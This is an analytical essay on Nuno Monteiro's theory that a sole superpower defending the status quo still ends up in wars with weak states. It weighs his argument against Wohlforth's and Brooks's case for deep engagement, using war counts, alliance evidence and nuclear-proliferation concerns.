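# Defensive dominance: why a dominant power that only defends the status quo still ends up at war

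## What defensive dominance means and where the idea comes from

Defensive dominance is the grand strategy of a sole superpower that tries to keep the world's borders, alliances and distribution of power as they are, by force if necessary. The term comes from *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article by the Yale political scientist Nuno Monteiro about how a world with only one great power works. He claimed that although this strategy seeks no gains, it still draws the superpower into wars with weak states that reject the existing order. His only case is the United States after the Cold War because, in his view, no earlier state was a sole superpower.

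The United States fought four wars against other states in the two decades after 1989: over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. By Monteiro's count, it was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years from 1990 to 2011. That period makes up less than a tenth of American history but accounts for more than a quarter of the country's time at war. One would expect a state defending the status quo to fight less, since it already has the arrangements it wants and nobody is strong enough to take them away. Monteiro also found that great powers spent 18 percent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, when there were several, compared with 16 percent for the two Cold War superpowers and 59 percent for the United States on its own.

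Some of those wars had little to do with defending the status quo, so how strongly the numbers count against defensive dominance depends on what the term covers.

### One great power

Monteiro calls a system unipolar when it contains many formally independent states and exactly one great power. That rules out empire, in which the other societies lose their legal independence and the centre rules by playing them off against each other. It also rules out hegemony, which he defines as one state controlling how all the others behave abroad. A unipole (the usual word for the sole great power) can send troops anywhere but can't make everybody obey. The whole theory depends on that limit, because a superpower that could dictate to Iraq or Serbia would have no need to fight them.

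In "Unipolarity: A Structural Perspective", a chapter in a book edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), Robert Jervis wrote that calling the world unipolar neither praises American power nor accuses the United States of running an empire. Unipolarity is also rarer than it sounds. On Monteiro's reading, Napoleonic France wasn't a unipolar power because the British navy outmatched it at sea, and neither was the United States of 1945–49, because the Soviet army had the upper hand on land across Eurasia.

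The idea depends on what makes a power "great". Monteiro restated his two tests in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), which brought him together with three reviewers of the book he developed from the article. A great power must have a reasonable chance of not losing if the strongest state launches an all-out attack on it. It must also be able to sustain military and political operations in at least one important region beyond its own, on a scale similar to the strongest state's. Christopher Layne of Texas A&M University, one of the reviewers, would keep only the self-defence test. By that standard, China is already a great power and the world is not unipolar.

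Monteiro answered that definitions can be more or less useful but not right or wrong. He said his captures what was new after the Cold War, when the United States could decide to invade Afghanistan and Iraq without having to think hard about how China would react. That seems the right thing to measure for a theory about wars with weak states far from home. Monteiro granted that Layne's definition works as well as any for explaining why the most powerful states don't fight each other.

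### What counts as the status quo

Monteiro distinguishes three strategies for the superpower in a unipolar world. It can defend the status quo, try to change it in its own favor, or disengage from the world. He takes the status quo to have three parts: territorial arrangements, states' international alignments, and the global distribution of power. He then groups six narrower strategies from the American policy debate under his three, citing a 1996–97 survey by Barry Posen and Andrew Ross.

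| Strategy | Attitude to the status quo | Versions in the policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Keep all three parts | Offshore balancing: no standing commitments, but intervention to stop a rival great power from rising. Selective engagement: intervention in areas of strategic interest. Collective security: joint management through international institutions |
| Offensive dominance | Change at least one part in the unipole's favour | Primacy: regular use of force to further the unipole's interests, short of empire. Global empire: direct control of large areas |
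| Disengagement | Let others change it | Isolationism: force only to protect the unipole's own survival and territory |

Defensive dominance means preserving existing borders, alliances and the distribution of power, which is more than the word "defensive" suggests. A state that builds a nuclear weapon inside its own borders takes nobody's land and breaks no alliance, but it shifts the distribution of power, so a unipole that guards all three has a reason to stop it. It also has a reason to stop a government from changing sides. "Defensive" describes what the unipole wants to preserve, whoever attacks first, so a preventive war, begun to stop another state from becoming stronger later, can be defensive in this sense.

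Monteiro puts offshore balancing in the top row because an offshore balancer would still go abroad to prevent the rise of a competitor, and so would still defend the distribution of power. Its advocates, including Layne, present it as an alternative to American primacy, and it would bring most of the troops home. But under Monteiro's definition, a unipole disengages only if it leaves every region except its own, ends its alliances, withdraws its security guarantees and recalls its forward forces. He counts anything less as a selective form of defensive dominance, since weak states that see only a partial withdrawal will still plan for the superpower's return.

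So nearly every proposal for the United States to do somewhat less in the world still counts as defensive dominance. Because the label covers both stationing troops in Europe and keeping a navy offshore in reserve, evidence that defensive dominance leads to war can't show which of the two policies is responsible.

### Major powers, minor powers and the ones that refuse

Monteiro divides all states other than the unipole into major and minor powers. A major power can't project force as the unipole does, but it can defend itself well enough to deter an attack by anyone. In practice he equates this with having nuclear weapons, and in 2011 he listed China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom as major powers. All other states are minor powers, so Japan is in the same class as the Pacific island of Niue, although Japan's economy is about a million times larger.

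Jeffrey Taliaferro of Tufts University, another reviewer in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, questioned why a North Korea with a ruined economy should outrank Germany and Japan, which have large economies, sizable conventional forces and a central place in their regions. Monteiro conceded that the line was arbitrary and produced "some awkward bedfellows". He kept it because he wanted to know which states the superpower could safely attack, and wealth without a deterrent made little difference to that. He added that nuclear weapons were only the most convenient measure of the ability to deter, and that some future military technology might serve the same purpose.

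A minor power can become a major power, as North Korea did. Monteiro treats it as a minor power through the 1990s, when it worked on a nuclear programme dating from the 1960s but avoided an open breakout, apparently because it understood that the United States might respond with preventive war. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told their American counterparts that they had nuclear weapons. By the time of the article, North Korea was listed as a major power because it was much harder to threaten, although it was no richer than before.

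Most minor powers accommodate the unipole, which means that they accept its preferences without necessarily courting its favour. The theory concerns those that refuse, called recalcitrant minor powers. Iran is an example, as was North Korea before it had the bomb, and Monteiro also names Cuba and Venezuela. Political scientists use "balancing" for any effort to offset another state's power, either internally, by arming, or externally, by finding allies. During the Cold War, a small state at odds with Washington could seek Moscow's protection. A unipolar world has no second great power, so a recalcitrant state can neither deter the unipole nor find a patron strong enough to protect it. Monteiro calls this position extreme self-help, and the routes to war in his theory start from it.

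If a state counts as recalcitrant because it refuses the unipole, it is unsurprising that the unipole's wars are with recalcitrant states. A fair test therefore has to identify the recalcitrant states before a war begins. Monteiro partly addresses this problem by saying in advance which states are likely to refuse, chiefly those with a grievance against a neighbour that the unipole protects. But he also says that his theory does not predict which particular states will end up in a conflict.

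### From milieu goals to a theory of unipolarity

The idea that a powerful state might care more about its surroundings than its possessions predates unipolarity. In *Discord and Collaboration* (1962), Arnold Wolfers distinguished "possession goals", such as a province or a port, from "milieu goals", which concern the shape of the environment a nation operates in. Monteiro borrows this distinction to explain his own, describing a defensively dominant unipole as one that pursues milieu goals.

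Thirty years after Wolfers, a Pentagon document stated one such goal bluntly. In March 1992 the *New York Times* reported on a leaked draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, which was to steer military planning for the fiscal years 1994–99. The draft, which Layne quotes in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, aimed to maintain the means of "deterring potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". The administration of George H. W. Bush later dropped the draft, but Layne sees the aim surviving in the strategy papers of the next three presidents, most plainly in the 2002 National Security Strategy, which sought to keep any other power from "surpassing, or equaling" American power. Of the three parts of the status quo, the 1992 sentence concerns the distribution of power. It does not indicate what Washington would do about a border dispute between two weak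 states, the question Iraq had raised two years earlier.

Scholars at the time mostly argued about how long unipolarity would last. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had written of a "unipolar moment" in 1990, and for the rest of the decade the prevailing view was that other great powers would soon catch up. Monteiro (2014) recalls in *The Sources of Competition under Unipolarity* that Layne expected them to do so by 2010. Scholars who thought unipolarity was about to end had little reason to ask whether it was peaceful.

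In a 1999 article, "The Stability of a Unipolar World", William Wohlforth argued that American preponderance would last for decades and keep the peace, because no state could hope to win a contest with the United States. Monteiro notes that this closely resembles the leaked guidance of 1992. In his own article, he agrees that wars between great powers are impossible when there is only one, but disputes that every other state will fall into line. He also points out that Wohlforth simply assumed the unipole would defend the status quo, when it might just as well try to change it or disengage from the world.

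Monteiro also wrote that scholars had no theory of how unipolar systems operate. Wohlforth (2012), in *Review of Unrest Assured*, thought this was overstated. He wrote that the field had plenty of competing conjectures about unipolarity, on alliances, bargaining, institutions and much else, but no single theory that most scholars accepted.

### What the 2014 book added

The article left a loose end. If defensive dominance means freezing the distribution of power, what should the unipole do about a country like China, which grows richer every year without firing a shot? Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, the book that followed in 2014, deals with this by splitting grand strategy in two. The military choice is still among defence, offence and disengagement. Next to it stands an economic choice: the unipole can accommodate the growth of other major powers or try to contain it, for instance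 by restricting their trade, investment or supplies of raw materials. Defensive accommodation is his name for defensive dominance in military matters combined with acceptance of that growth. (The word "accommodate" has turned round here. In the article weak states accommodate the unipole, and now the unipole accommodates strong ones.)

Monteiro recommends this combination to the United States, and his argument depends on nuclear weapons. A major power with a nuclear arsenal is already assured of survival. If its economic prospects are also safe, it has little reason to pay for a military that could rival the American one worldwide, but containment would give it one. Monteiro acknowledges that, under accommodation, another country's economy may in time overtake the American one.

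In the chapter *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, Monteiro (2014) distinguishes two costs a unipole's strategy can have. The competition cost arises when major powers start to build up against the unipole, which could end its lead. The conflict cost is the wars the strategy draws it into. He argues that defensive accommodation avoids the competition cost but still leads to recurrent wars with minor powers.

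This changes the advice a good deal. The article called both kinds of dominance self-defeating "in a sense" and named disengagement as the best course for a unipole that only wants to stay out of wars. The book treats dominance as worth the wars. In a prospectus written a year before the book appeared and also titled *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro (2013) said the choice should depend on the losses from a major-power war, the losses from wars against minor powers, and the benefits of being on top. He judged that the United States loses little in wars with minor powers and benefits greatly from its position. A reader who weighs the losses from Iraq differently can accept the theory and still reject the recommendation.

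Two of the reviewers in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues doubted that defensive accommodation is an option. Layne noted that the United States already dominates Europe and East Asia, the regions where Russia and China want to displace it. Michael Beckley of Tufts listed features of the existing order that Chinese leaders want gone, including Taiwan's quasi-independence and the American alliances along China's coast. A promise to preserve the status quo may not seem very accommodating to a government that objects to it. Both objections concern major powers, though, so they don't affect the argument about weak states.

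### When and where the United States followed it

A unipole can follow different strategies in different regions. Monteiro dates the end of the Cold War to 1989, when the Soviet Union let its client states in Eastern Europe choose their own course. He describes American strategy from then until September 2001 as generally defensive dominance, except in Africa, from which the United States largely disengaged after leaving Somalia in 1994. In his account, the United States was on the offensive in the Middle East between late 2001 and 2005 but stayed defensive in Europe and East Asia. He counts the overthrow of the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq as part of the Middle East offensive.

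Parts of this dating are debatable. The book itself says that Washington maintained and "often" augmented its role in Europe during the 1990s, and that it kept a sizable force in the Middle East for the first time. Either could be seen as a change in the unipole's favour. The starting point is also uncertain. Beckley, in the roundtable, dates unipolarity from 1991, and the Soviet Union lasted until that December, ten months after the Gulf War ended.

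The dating also matters for the war count. Of Monteiro's thirteen war years, only 1991 and 1999 fall before September 2001. The other eleven are every year from 2001 to 2011. From 1990 to 2000, the United States was at war in two years out of eleven, or 18 percent, the same share as for the great powers before 1945. The frequency of new wars supports his case better. Two wars began in those eleven years, which is also 18 percent a year, compared with 4.2 percent per great power before 1945 and 3.4 percent during the Cold War. But that rate is based on only two wars, and by Beckley's dating one of them came too early to count.

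## The view that a guarded status quo keeps the peace

Scholars who think that defensive dominance keeps the peace know that the United States went on fighting after 1989, but they judge an international system first by whether its strongest states fight each other, and since the Cold War these haven't. The two world wars killed roughly 100 million people, far more than the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A system that makes another world war very unlikely could therefore be worth having even with a fair number of small wars.

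### Why nobody would take on the guarantor

The logic comes from Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*. Two states qualified as superpowers in 1990, he noted, and only one remained. In earlier systems, rivalry over who would lead was an important source of war. But a state that wants to replace the leader needs some prospect of beating it, either in war or in a long contest of arms and money. Wohlforth thought no state had that prospect, and that none would do anything likely to provoke "the focused enmity of the United States". Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, pointed out that the obvious challengers had since fallen back. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia had declined and Japan had stagnated.

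Even if no state challenges the leader, the other major powers could still fight among themselves, and preventing that requires the leader to act. Two states with a quarrel would normally arm against each other and look for allies. If a much stronger state stands ready to step in, the outcome depends on whom it backs, and Monteiro quotes Wohlforth's view that there can then be "little doubt about which party will prevail". Neither side gains much by preparing for a contest that a third party will decide. Wohlforth also thought the leader had the means and the motive to maintain security institutions, which would ease local conflicts and limit expensive arms competition.

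The last step in the argument concerns whether second-tier states balance against the leader or "bandwagon", meaning side with the stronger party. Wohlforth expected them to bandwagon for as long as balancing remained prohibitively expensive. His later article, *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, added a motive unrelated to expense. He argued that people care about rank for its own sake, and that when one state is clearly on top, there is less doubt about rank to fight over. He conceded that this would be hard to test because status is so mixed up with other aims in real politics.

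Wohlforth wrote that his argument applied "with less force" to competition between regional powers, or between a second-tier state and a weaker one without close ties to the leader. This limit matters a great deal for the wars of the period, and Monteiro complained that Wohlforth never followed it up. Monteiro also thought Wohlforth had treated balancing as equally prohibitive for every state, when some weak states have much more to lose than others by going along. Maximilian Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, thought Monteiro went too far in the other direction. He objected that Monteiro makes wars with small states look so likely that American diplomacy has no room to avoid them, and leaves out how the link between security and economics affects smaller states.

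Wohlforth later accepted a good part of the criticism. In his review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) wrote that his own earlier theory had covered only conflict among major powers and was incomplete even there. American preponderance can explain why nobody tries to overthrow the leader, but explaining why the other major powers rarely clash with each other also requires the leader's decision to provide security in the most important regions. On this account, the peace depends on a strategy as well as on the distribution of power, and the strategy is roughly what Monteiro calls defensive dominance. Wohlforth had already named an American failure to stay involved in the world as the principal threat to the arrangement in his 1999 article.

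### Deep engagement

Thirteen years later, Wohlforth defended the strategy itself in *Don't Come Home, America*, written with Stephen Brooks, his colleague at Dartmouth, and John Ikenberry of Princeton. They wrote after the Iraq War and the financial crisis, when by their account most scholars of American grand strategy wanted the United States to pull back. They called the existing strategy "deep engagement", a term they took from the political scientist Joseph Nye. It means keeping security commitments to partners in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East, backing them with a large military presence abroad, and leading the international institutions that go with them.

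They avoided the word "primacy" because they regard primacy as a fact, not a strategy. In their view, the United States would still have the greatest potential power in the world if it brought every soldier home. They also denied that deep engagement requires regularly using force or overthrowing the international status quo. Deep engagement is therefore close to defensive dominance, but it includes revising global institutions on terms favourable to the United States, and Monteiro's three-part status quo does not include institutions.

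A guarantee of this kind works partly through the soldiers stationed on the ally's territory. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of *America Abroad*, a later book by Brooks and Wohlforth, American deployments in Western Europe served as trip wires that would credibly trigger a military response to an attack. A promise to fight for an ally is easy to doubt, but it is more believable when an attack on the ally would also kill Americans.

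The guarantee is also supposed to discourage the ally from arming itself. A state that arms for its own protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe (the "security dilemma"). An ally that trusts the guarantee can avoid this. Brooks and colleagues give the example of South Korea in the 1970s. After the Nixon administration began to trim American commitments, South Korea took its first steps towards a nuclear weapon, including a deal with France for a plutonium reprocessing plant. In April 1975, the United States pressed South Korea to cancel the programme and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later that year, the South Korean government indicated that it would have to restart the programme if it lost American nuclear protection.

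The South Korean case is decent evidence that guarantees discourage allies from arming, because Seoul's interest in a bomb grew when the American guarantee looked weaker. But it dates from the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, so it does little to show whether having only one guarantor makes the world calmer. South Korea was also an ally, so Washington could threaten to withhold protection, which wouldn't work against a government that never had any.

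Critics of deep engagement have long worried that a protected ally will pick fights and drag its protector in. Brooks and colleagues reply that great powers anticipate this and write their alliance agreements to guard against it, so clear cases are nearly impossible to find. They cite a study by Jesse Johnson and Brett Leeds covering almost two centuries, which found that defensive alliances deter others from starting disputes and found no evidence that states with defensive allies start more of them. They also point to Taiwan. In 2002–03 and again in 2007–08, the United States openly opposed Taiwanese moves to change the status quo across the strait while also deterring China from using force.

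The statistical finding is less decisive than it sounds, because great powers choose their allies and may avoid governments that look likely to cause trouble. In that case, some of the allies' good behaviour predates the treaty. The reply also covers only wars that an ally starts. Well-drafted treaties don't help when someone attacks a state the superpower protects, or when the superpower attacks first to stop an enemy from becoming stronger.

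### Does anybody push back?

Brooks and colleagues report that several comprehensive analyses found no major powers balancing against the United States, either by forming alliances or by arming to match it. Twenty years should have been long enough for some of the resistance that critics of American leadership describe to appear. Brooks and colleagues treat the George W. Bush years as a hard test because many scholars expected his policies to alarm other states. Michael Beckley examined United Nations votes, arms sales to American adversaries and foreign public opinion, and found no consistent trend apart from political resistance to the invasion of Iraq.

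Their explanation is partly geographical. Past leading states had rival great powers next door, while oceans separate the United States from its rivals. They also argue that deep engagement slows the spread of military power. Allied governments have most of the world's advanced armed forces, and Washington can use its guarantees to stop them from selling the technology on. They cite the embargo on military sales to China, in force since 1989.

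All of this evidence concerns major powers, though, and Monteiro's argument is about weak states. The findings of Brooks and colleagues about China, Russia and Europe therefore don't show whether Iraq or Iran will accommodate.

The lack of resistance to a superpower is good news for anyone worried about a great-power war, but it also leaves the superpower free to start small wars and foolish ones. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth recall setting out to write a paper on the outside constraints that the Bush administration was ignoring. They never finished it, because either the theories didn't imply the strong constraints that scholars had read into them, or there was little evidence that the constraints mattered for the United States.

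Brooks and colleagues accept this more readily than one might expect. They write that any defence of deep engagement has to admit that it raises the opportunity, and so the probability, of American use of force compared with true disengagement. Their answer is that the objection "essentially boils down to one case: Iraq". By their calculation, that war caused 67 percent of the casualties and 64 percent of the budget costs of all the wars the United States had fought since 1990. Afghanistan accounts for another 27 and 26 percent. Every other intervention together, including the Gulf War, Bosnia, Kosovo and Libya, comes to 3 percent of the casualties and 10 percent of the costs. (The casualty figures run to 2010 and the costs to 2011.)

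These numbers make the average intervention look cheap, but it seems generous to call Iraq an outlier when Iraq and Afghanistan are two of the four wars on Monteiro's list. If a risk consists almost entirely of rare and very expensive events, leaving those events out makes the estimated cost too low. Much therefore depends on whether the United States would fight another war like Iraq. Brooks and colleagues thought it would not. After Vietnam, it avoided large expeditions for the rest of the Cold War, although the international system kept the same basic structure and American military power had recovered by the 1980s. They expected Iraq to have a similar effect, and pointed to the Pentagon's guidance of January 2012, under which it would no longer size its forces for large, prolonged stability operations.

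This reply somewhat weakens the claim that the strategy dooms the United States to repeat Iraq, and it fits Wohlforth's view that unipolarity made these wars possible but not inevitable. It also means that the strategy's safety depends partly on voters and officials remembering the last disaster, and the pause after Vietnam lasted until 1991.

### What would happen without the guarantor

The case for staying depends on a comparison with a withdrawal that has never been tried. Brooks and colleagues call withdrawal "a massive experiment" and admit that scholarship can't be certain of the outcome. Their forecast differs by region. Few specialists expect great-power rivalry to return to Europe, but many doubt that European governments would pay for their own defence. In the Middle East, Brooks and colleagues worry about what Israel, Egypt and Saudi Arabia might do if left alone. They are most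 pessimistic about East Asia, where specialists think that Japan and South Korea would probably acquire a nuclear capacity and alarm China.

The disagreement is about what states want. Defensive realists, who believe states mainly seek safety, think the major states of Europe and Asia could manage without the United States, because conquest is expensive and governments can signal peaceful intentions. Offensive realists expect arms races and bids for regional dominance if the Americans leave. Brooks and colleagues don't fully agree with either school. They argue that governments also want prestige and status, and that even a fairly secure state may compete hard for them, so the optimistic forecast depends on leaders never acting on those motives.

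Supporters of this view worry most about the spread of nuclear weapons. The American diplomat Dennis Ross says King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia told him in 2009 that Saudi Arabia would get nuclear weapons if Iran did. Some advocates of withdrawal reply that nuclear deterrence would keep such states at peace. Brooks and colleagues answer that this requires almost every new nuclear state to have rational leaders, secure weapons and competent organisations, and that confidence in all of this should fall as the number of nuclear states rises from nine to twenty or forty. The last point seems right to me, since each additional nuclear state adds another chance of failure, whatever one thinks of any particular country.

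### The argument in 2026

Defenders of this view have had to adjust to a weaker American lead. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) wrote that the United States had become less dominant over the previous twenty years but remained safely at the top. A critical reply published by CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, summarizes their case as three claims: only the United States and China are plausible great powers, China faces high technological barriers to catching up, and other states still don't meaningfully balance against the United States. The critic thinks the same indicators show that unipolarity is over.

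By 2026, much of the writing on this side describes an order that is ending. Robert Kagan of the Brookings Institution argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the United States could still guarantee the order but that Donald Trump had chosen to stop. According to a summary by the Russian-language news site Meduza, *Трамп разрушает прежний мир — и возвращает его в XIX век* (2026), Kagan thinks that systems with several great powers have always led to wars. His example is the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, which avoided a general European war for a century but not the Crimean War or the Franco-Prussian War. After 1945, states such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan accepted American dominance because they trusted the United States to protect them and not exploit them.

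That last condition isn't in Wohlforth's 1999 argument, which explains peace mainly by the size of the American lead. Ikenberry had made a similar point about institutions and acceptance years earlier. Monteiro objected that it explains peace by the character of the United States rather than by unipolarity, and that those institutions already existed at the start of the Cold War. Kagan's version makes a different prediction from Wohlforth's. If preponderance alone keeps the peace, allies should keep siding with a superpower that bullies them, because they are still too weak to resist. If the peace also depends on restraint, it could fail even without a decline in American power.

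Others have restated the simpler claim that rules need an enforcer. In *What comes after America's retreat?*, Skidelsky (2026) accepts that treaties bind states to some extent because it is in their interest to comply, but he thinks international law depends crucially on a leading power able and willing to enforce it. In *After Hegemony*, Rose credits the order Washington built with unprecedented peace among the great powers and hopes its replacement will work "remotely as well".

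The guarantor's willingness may be the weaker of the two conditions. Wertheim (2026), in *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, argues that American aims abroad have grown more demanding while Americans have asked for more attention to their own affairs. IP Quarterly's *The Wider View* grants that Brooks and Wohlforth were right in their day, when the American lead was so wide that no rival could exploit Washington's mistakes, but holds that the lead has since shrunk and mistakes now do more damage. Both criticisms concern the view's conditions, and neither disputes that a strong and committed guarantor would keep the major powers from fighting.

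### Counting the wars

Monteiro's figures on years spent at war seem to count heavily against this view, but much depends on what he divides by. He counts in great-power years, meaning one year lived through by one great power, so a year with six great powers counts six times. The last column of this table is simple arithmetic on his figures and doesn't appear in his article.

| Period | Calendar years | Great-power years | Of those, at war | Wars involving a great power | Wars per great-power year | Wars per calendar year |
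|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 130 | 791 | 143 (18%) | 33 | 4.2% | 0.25 |
| Two great powers, 1946–89 | 44 | 88 | 14 (16%) | 3 | 3.4% | 0.07 |
| One great power, 1990–2011 | 22 | 22 | 13 (59%) | 4 | 18.2% | 0.18 |

Per great-power year, wars are more than four times as frequent under unipolarity as in either earlier period. Per calendar year, unipolarity ranks second, below the era of several great powers but well above the Cold War. Monteiro describes the 4.2 percent as the chance that a war involving a great power would break out "in any given year", but it is the rate per great-power year. The rate per calendar year is much higher, since 33 wars in 130 years is about one every four years.

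Both ways of dividing are valid. Counting wars per great power shows whether a state fights more when it is alone at the top, which is largely what Monteiro's theory is about, but the count per calendar year is the better measure of how often the world sees such a war. His claim that unipolarity is the most conflict-prone system seems to be about how often these wars occur, and by that measure his own data contradict it.

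The ranking is also fragile. Four wars broke out in the 22 years of unipolarity, compared with the five or six expected at the pre-1945 rate and the one or two expected at the Cold War rate. If wars broke out independently at the Cold War rate, four or more would still occur in 22 years about one time in fifteen. Moving the start of unipolarity to 1992, after the Soviet collapse, puts the Gulf War in the earlier period and lowers the unipolar rate from 2.7 times the Cold War rate to 1.7 times.

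The share of years at war depends on how Afghanistan and Iraq are counted. They account for eleven of the thirteen war years, and Wohlforth points out that both soon stopped being wars between states. New governments took office, won international recognition and agreed to American help against insurgents. If each of the four wars counts only for the year in which it was fought against another government, the United States was at war in four of 22 years, or 18 percent, the same share as the great powers before 1945.

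That probably excludes too much, since the invasions led to the insurgencies and the soldiers were at war. But the comparison with earlier centuries is also uneven. Monteiro took his list from the Correlates of War project, which records wars between states separately from wars between states and non-state opponents. The interstate list omits most of Britain's colonial campaigns against peoples without a recognised state, while Monteiro's total includes the years of American counterinsurgency.

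Counting interventions rather than wars would make the United States' record look worse. Monteiro counts four wars and leaves out US operations in Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Libya, which Brooks and colleagues all include in their list of post-1990 interventions. These operations were small in cost and casualties, but they matter for measuring how often a superpower uses force.

Wohlforth rejected this whole approach, calling Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He wrote that unipolarity is "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." His alternative measures included the number of wars, the number of dead, the chance that any state will be at war in a given year, and the weight of military forces relative to the economy or population. He thought the best measure may be the chance that any individual will die in organised violence between groups. He claimed that,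 by all of these measures, the years since 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century.

He cited other researchers for this and gave no figures of his own, so readers can't check the size of the difference from the review alone. Monteiro didn't really contest the point about deaths. In the article, he allowed that recent wars may have been less deadly, but doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of unipolarity, and suggested that part of the decline came from the American choice to build an expensive military that keeps casualties low. In the later book, Monteiro wrote that international conflict was relatively low overall while American military activity was particularly high, which is possible when one state takes part in many of a small number of wars. The two men therefore agree on more of the record than their titles suggest.

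Both counts also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, since Monteiro's data end in 2011 and Wohlforth wrote in October 2012. That war makes the claim of "most peaceful ever" harder to repeat without new figures. It weakens the argument for guarantees less, because Ukraine had no American defence treaty and the deterrence that Brooks and colleagues describe applies to allies. Wohlforth's original caveat also allowed for a war between a major power and a weaker neighbour outside the leader's protection.

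### From counts to causes

Even if the period was unusually peaceful, American power may not be the reason. Nuclear weapons make war between major powers catastrophic, and they have existed since 1945, under bipolarity and then unipolarity. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow studied wars since 1648 and concluded that leading states had gone to war for standing far more often than for security or material interest. He shares Wohlforth's interest in status, but he expects fewer wars whatever the distribution of power, because ideas have changed and war no longer serves these motives well.

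Wohlforth cites Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has been falling over the whole of human history. If Pinker is right, the latest period would tend to look like the most peaceful one however many great powers it had. Wohlforth would need to show that violence fell faster after 1990 than this trend predicts, and that the guarantees were the reason.

Monteiro's numbers have the same weakness because his unipolar sample contains a single country, so we can't use its war record to separate the effects of being a unipole from the effects of being the United States. He acknowledged that the era was too short for a systematic test and that Washington had followed a strategy of dominance throughout, which left little to compare it with. He also noted, in support of his argument, that several theories would have predicted fewer years at war because the unipole was a democracy in a world with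 more democracies than ever.

Wohlforth suggested comparing conflicts that are as similar as possible but took place in different international systems. This would help test one of Monteiro's main assumptions, that weak states are worse off without a rival great power to protect them. Wohlforth doubts it, because protectors are unreliable in any system and because alliances can prolong or spread a war. Many scholars think that superpower backing made regional wars during the Cold War far deadlier.

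It might also be possible to compare regions. By Monteiro's dating, the United States largely disengaged from Africa after 1994 but stayed in Europe and East Asia. The wars in Congo that began in 1996 drew in the armies of several neighbours, which is roughly what Wohlforth would expect where nobody guarantees the peace. But African states were already poorer and often weaker, and few had ever had an American guarantee.

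## The view that guarding the status quo leads to wars with weak states

Monteiro accepts that a committed superpower can keep other strong states from fighting each other, but he argues that the same commitment can lead to wars with a few weak states. These states lose more than others under the existing order, have no strong protector, and respond in ways the superpower won't tolerate. War can follow in two ways. A weak state may start to arm, and the superpower attacks before it finishes. Or it may make a small change to the status quo, wrongly expecting the superpower to tolerate it.

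### Why most states accommodate and some don't

A state that accommodates the unipole gives up some of its freedom in foreign policy. Monteiro expects major powers to accept this loss, because their nuclear weapons will still protect them if the unipole turns hostile and because they gain a great deal from the existing order. He expects most minor powers to accept it too, since confronting a far stronger state would be worse. He and Wohlforth agree up to this point.

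They disagree about the minor powers with the most to lose. A minor power that accommodates relies on the unipole's goodwill, and can't ensure its own survival if it loses that goodwill. A government content with present borders and alliances may think the risk worth taking. But Monteiro argues that the unipole's strategy makes some governments discontented. To defend distant borders, the unipole needs local allies, and those allies are likely to have quarrelled with some of their neighbours. Once the unipole backs one side, the other is less able to improve its security or join regional arrangements, so the status quo is worth less to it.

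Governments that put a low value on the status quo take larger risks. Monteiro's examples are Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. The attackers knew they were much weaker, but they found the status quo unacceptable. Neither attack took place under unipolarity, so the examples support the general point about risk better than the claim that a sole superpower creates such governments.

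Monteiro acknowledges that a regime's ideology can also push it towards confrontation, but he leaves ideology out of the theory because it doesn't follow from the distribution of power. This seems like a large omission. The governments of Iran, North Korea and Cuba all had ideological quarrels with Washington long before 1989. Unipolarity therefore can't explain why they first refused to accommodate the United States, and can at most explain why refusing became more dangerous.

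### Living without a patron

In a world with several great powers, alliances can turn a small dispute into a confrontation between two of them, because when one threatens a small state, the small state's sponsor responds. Under unipolarity, no other state is strong enough to act as sponsor. The dispute stays between the unipole and the weak state, so the unipole has much less to fear from it.

Monteiro doubts that China or Russia could protect weak states from the unipole. Both powers' survival is already secure, so they have little reason to risk a clash with the unipole on another state's behalf. They also can't send large forces far from home.

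The lack of a great-power sponsor is the only condition of extreme self-help that is unique to unipolarity. Small states have always lacked a higher authority to protect them, been unsure what others intend, and been unable to deter a great power. Monteiro concedes that great-power guarantees were often unreliable in earlier systems, which narrows the difference somewhat. Still, even an unreliable sponsor offers some protection, because an attacker has to consider the chance that it will intervene.

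The unipole's intentions also matter more when a weak state has no patron. A defensively dominant unipole promises only to keep things as they are, but little outside its borders can make it keep that promise. Monteiro quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that even if a dominant power behaves with restraint, "weaker states will worry about its future behavior". The worry was reasonable, since by Monteiro's dating American strategy in the Middle East turned from defence to offence within months in late 2001.

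### Arming and the demand to stop

A state in this position tries to make itself harder to attack. It can strengthen its conventional defences or prepare asymmetric methods, such as insurgency, that hurt a stronger army without fighting it directly. In Monteiro's view, it will most likely also try to get nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. If it succeeds, it becomes a major power and is no longer in extreme self-help.

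The unipole has good reasons to stop a weak state from acquiring nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed opponent is almost impossible to coerce or overthrow, and it is very hard to disarm. Its neighbours may arm in response, which would force the unipole to spend more on defence or accept a smaller lead. A hostile new major power might also encourage other states to balance against the unipole. So the unipole demands that the weak state give up its nuclear programme, the weak state refuses, and a preventive war becomes likely.

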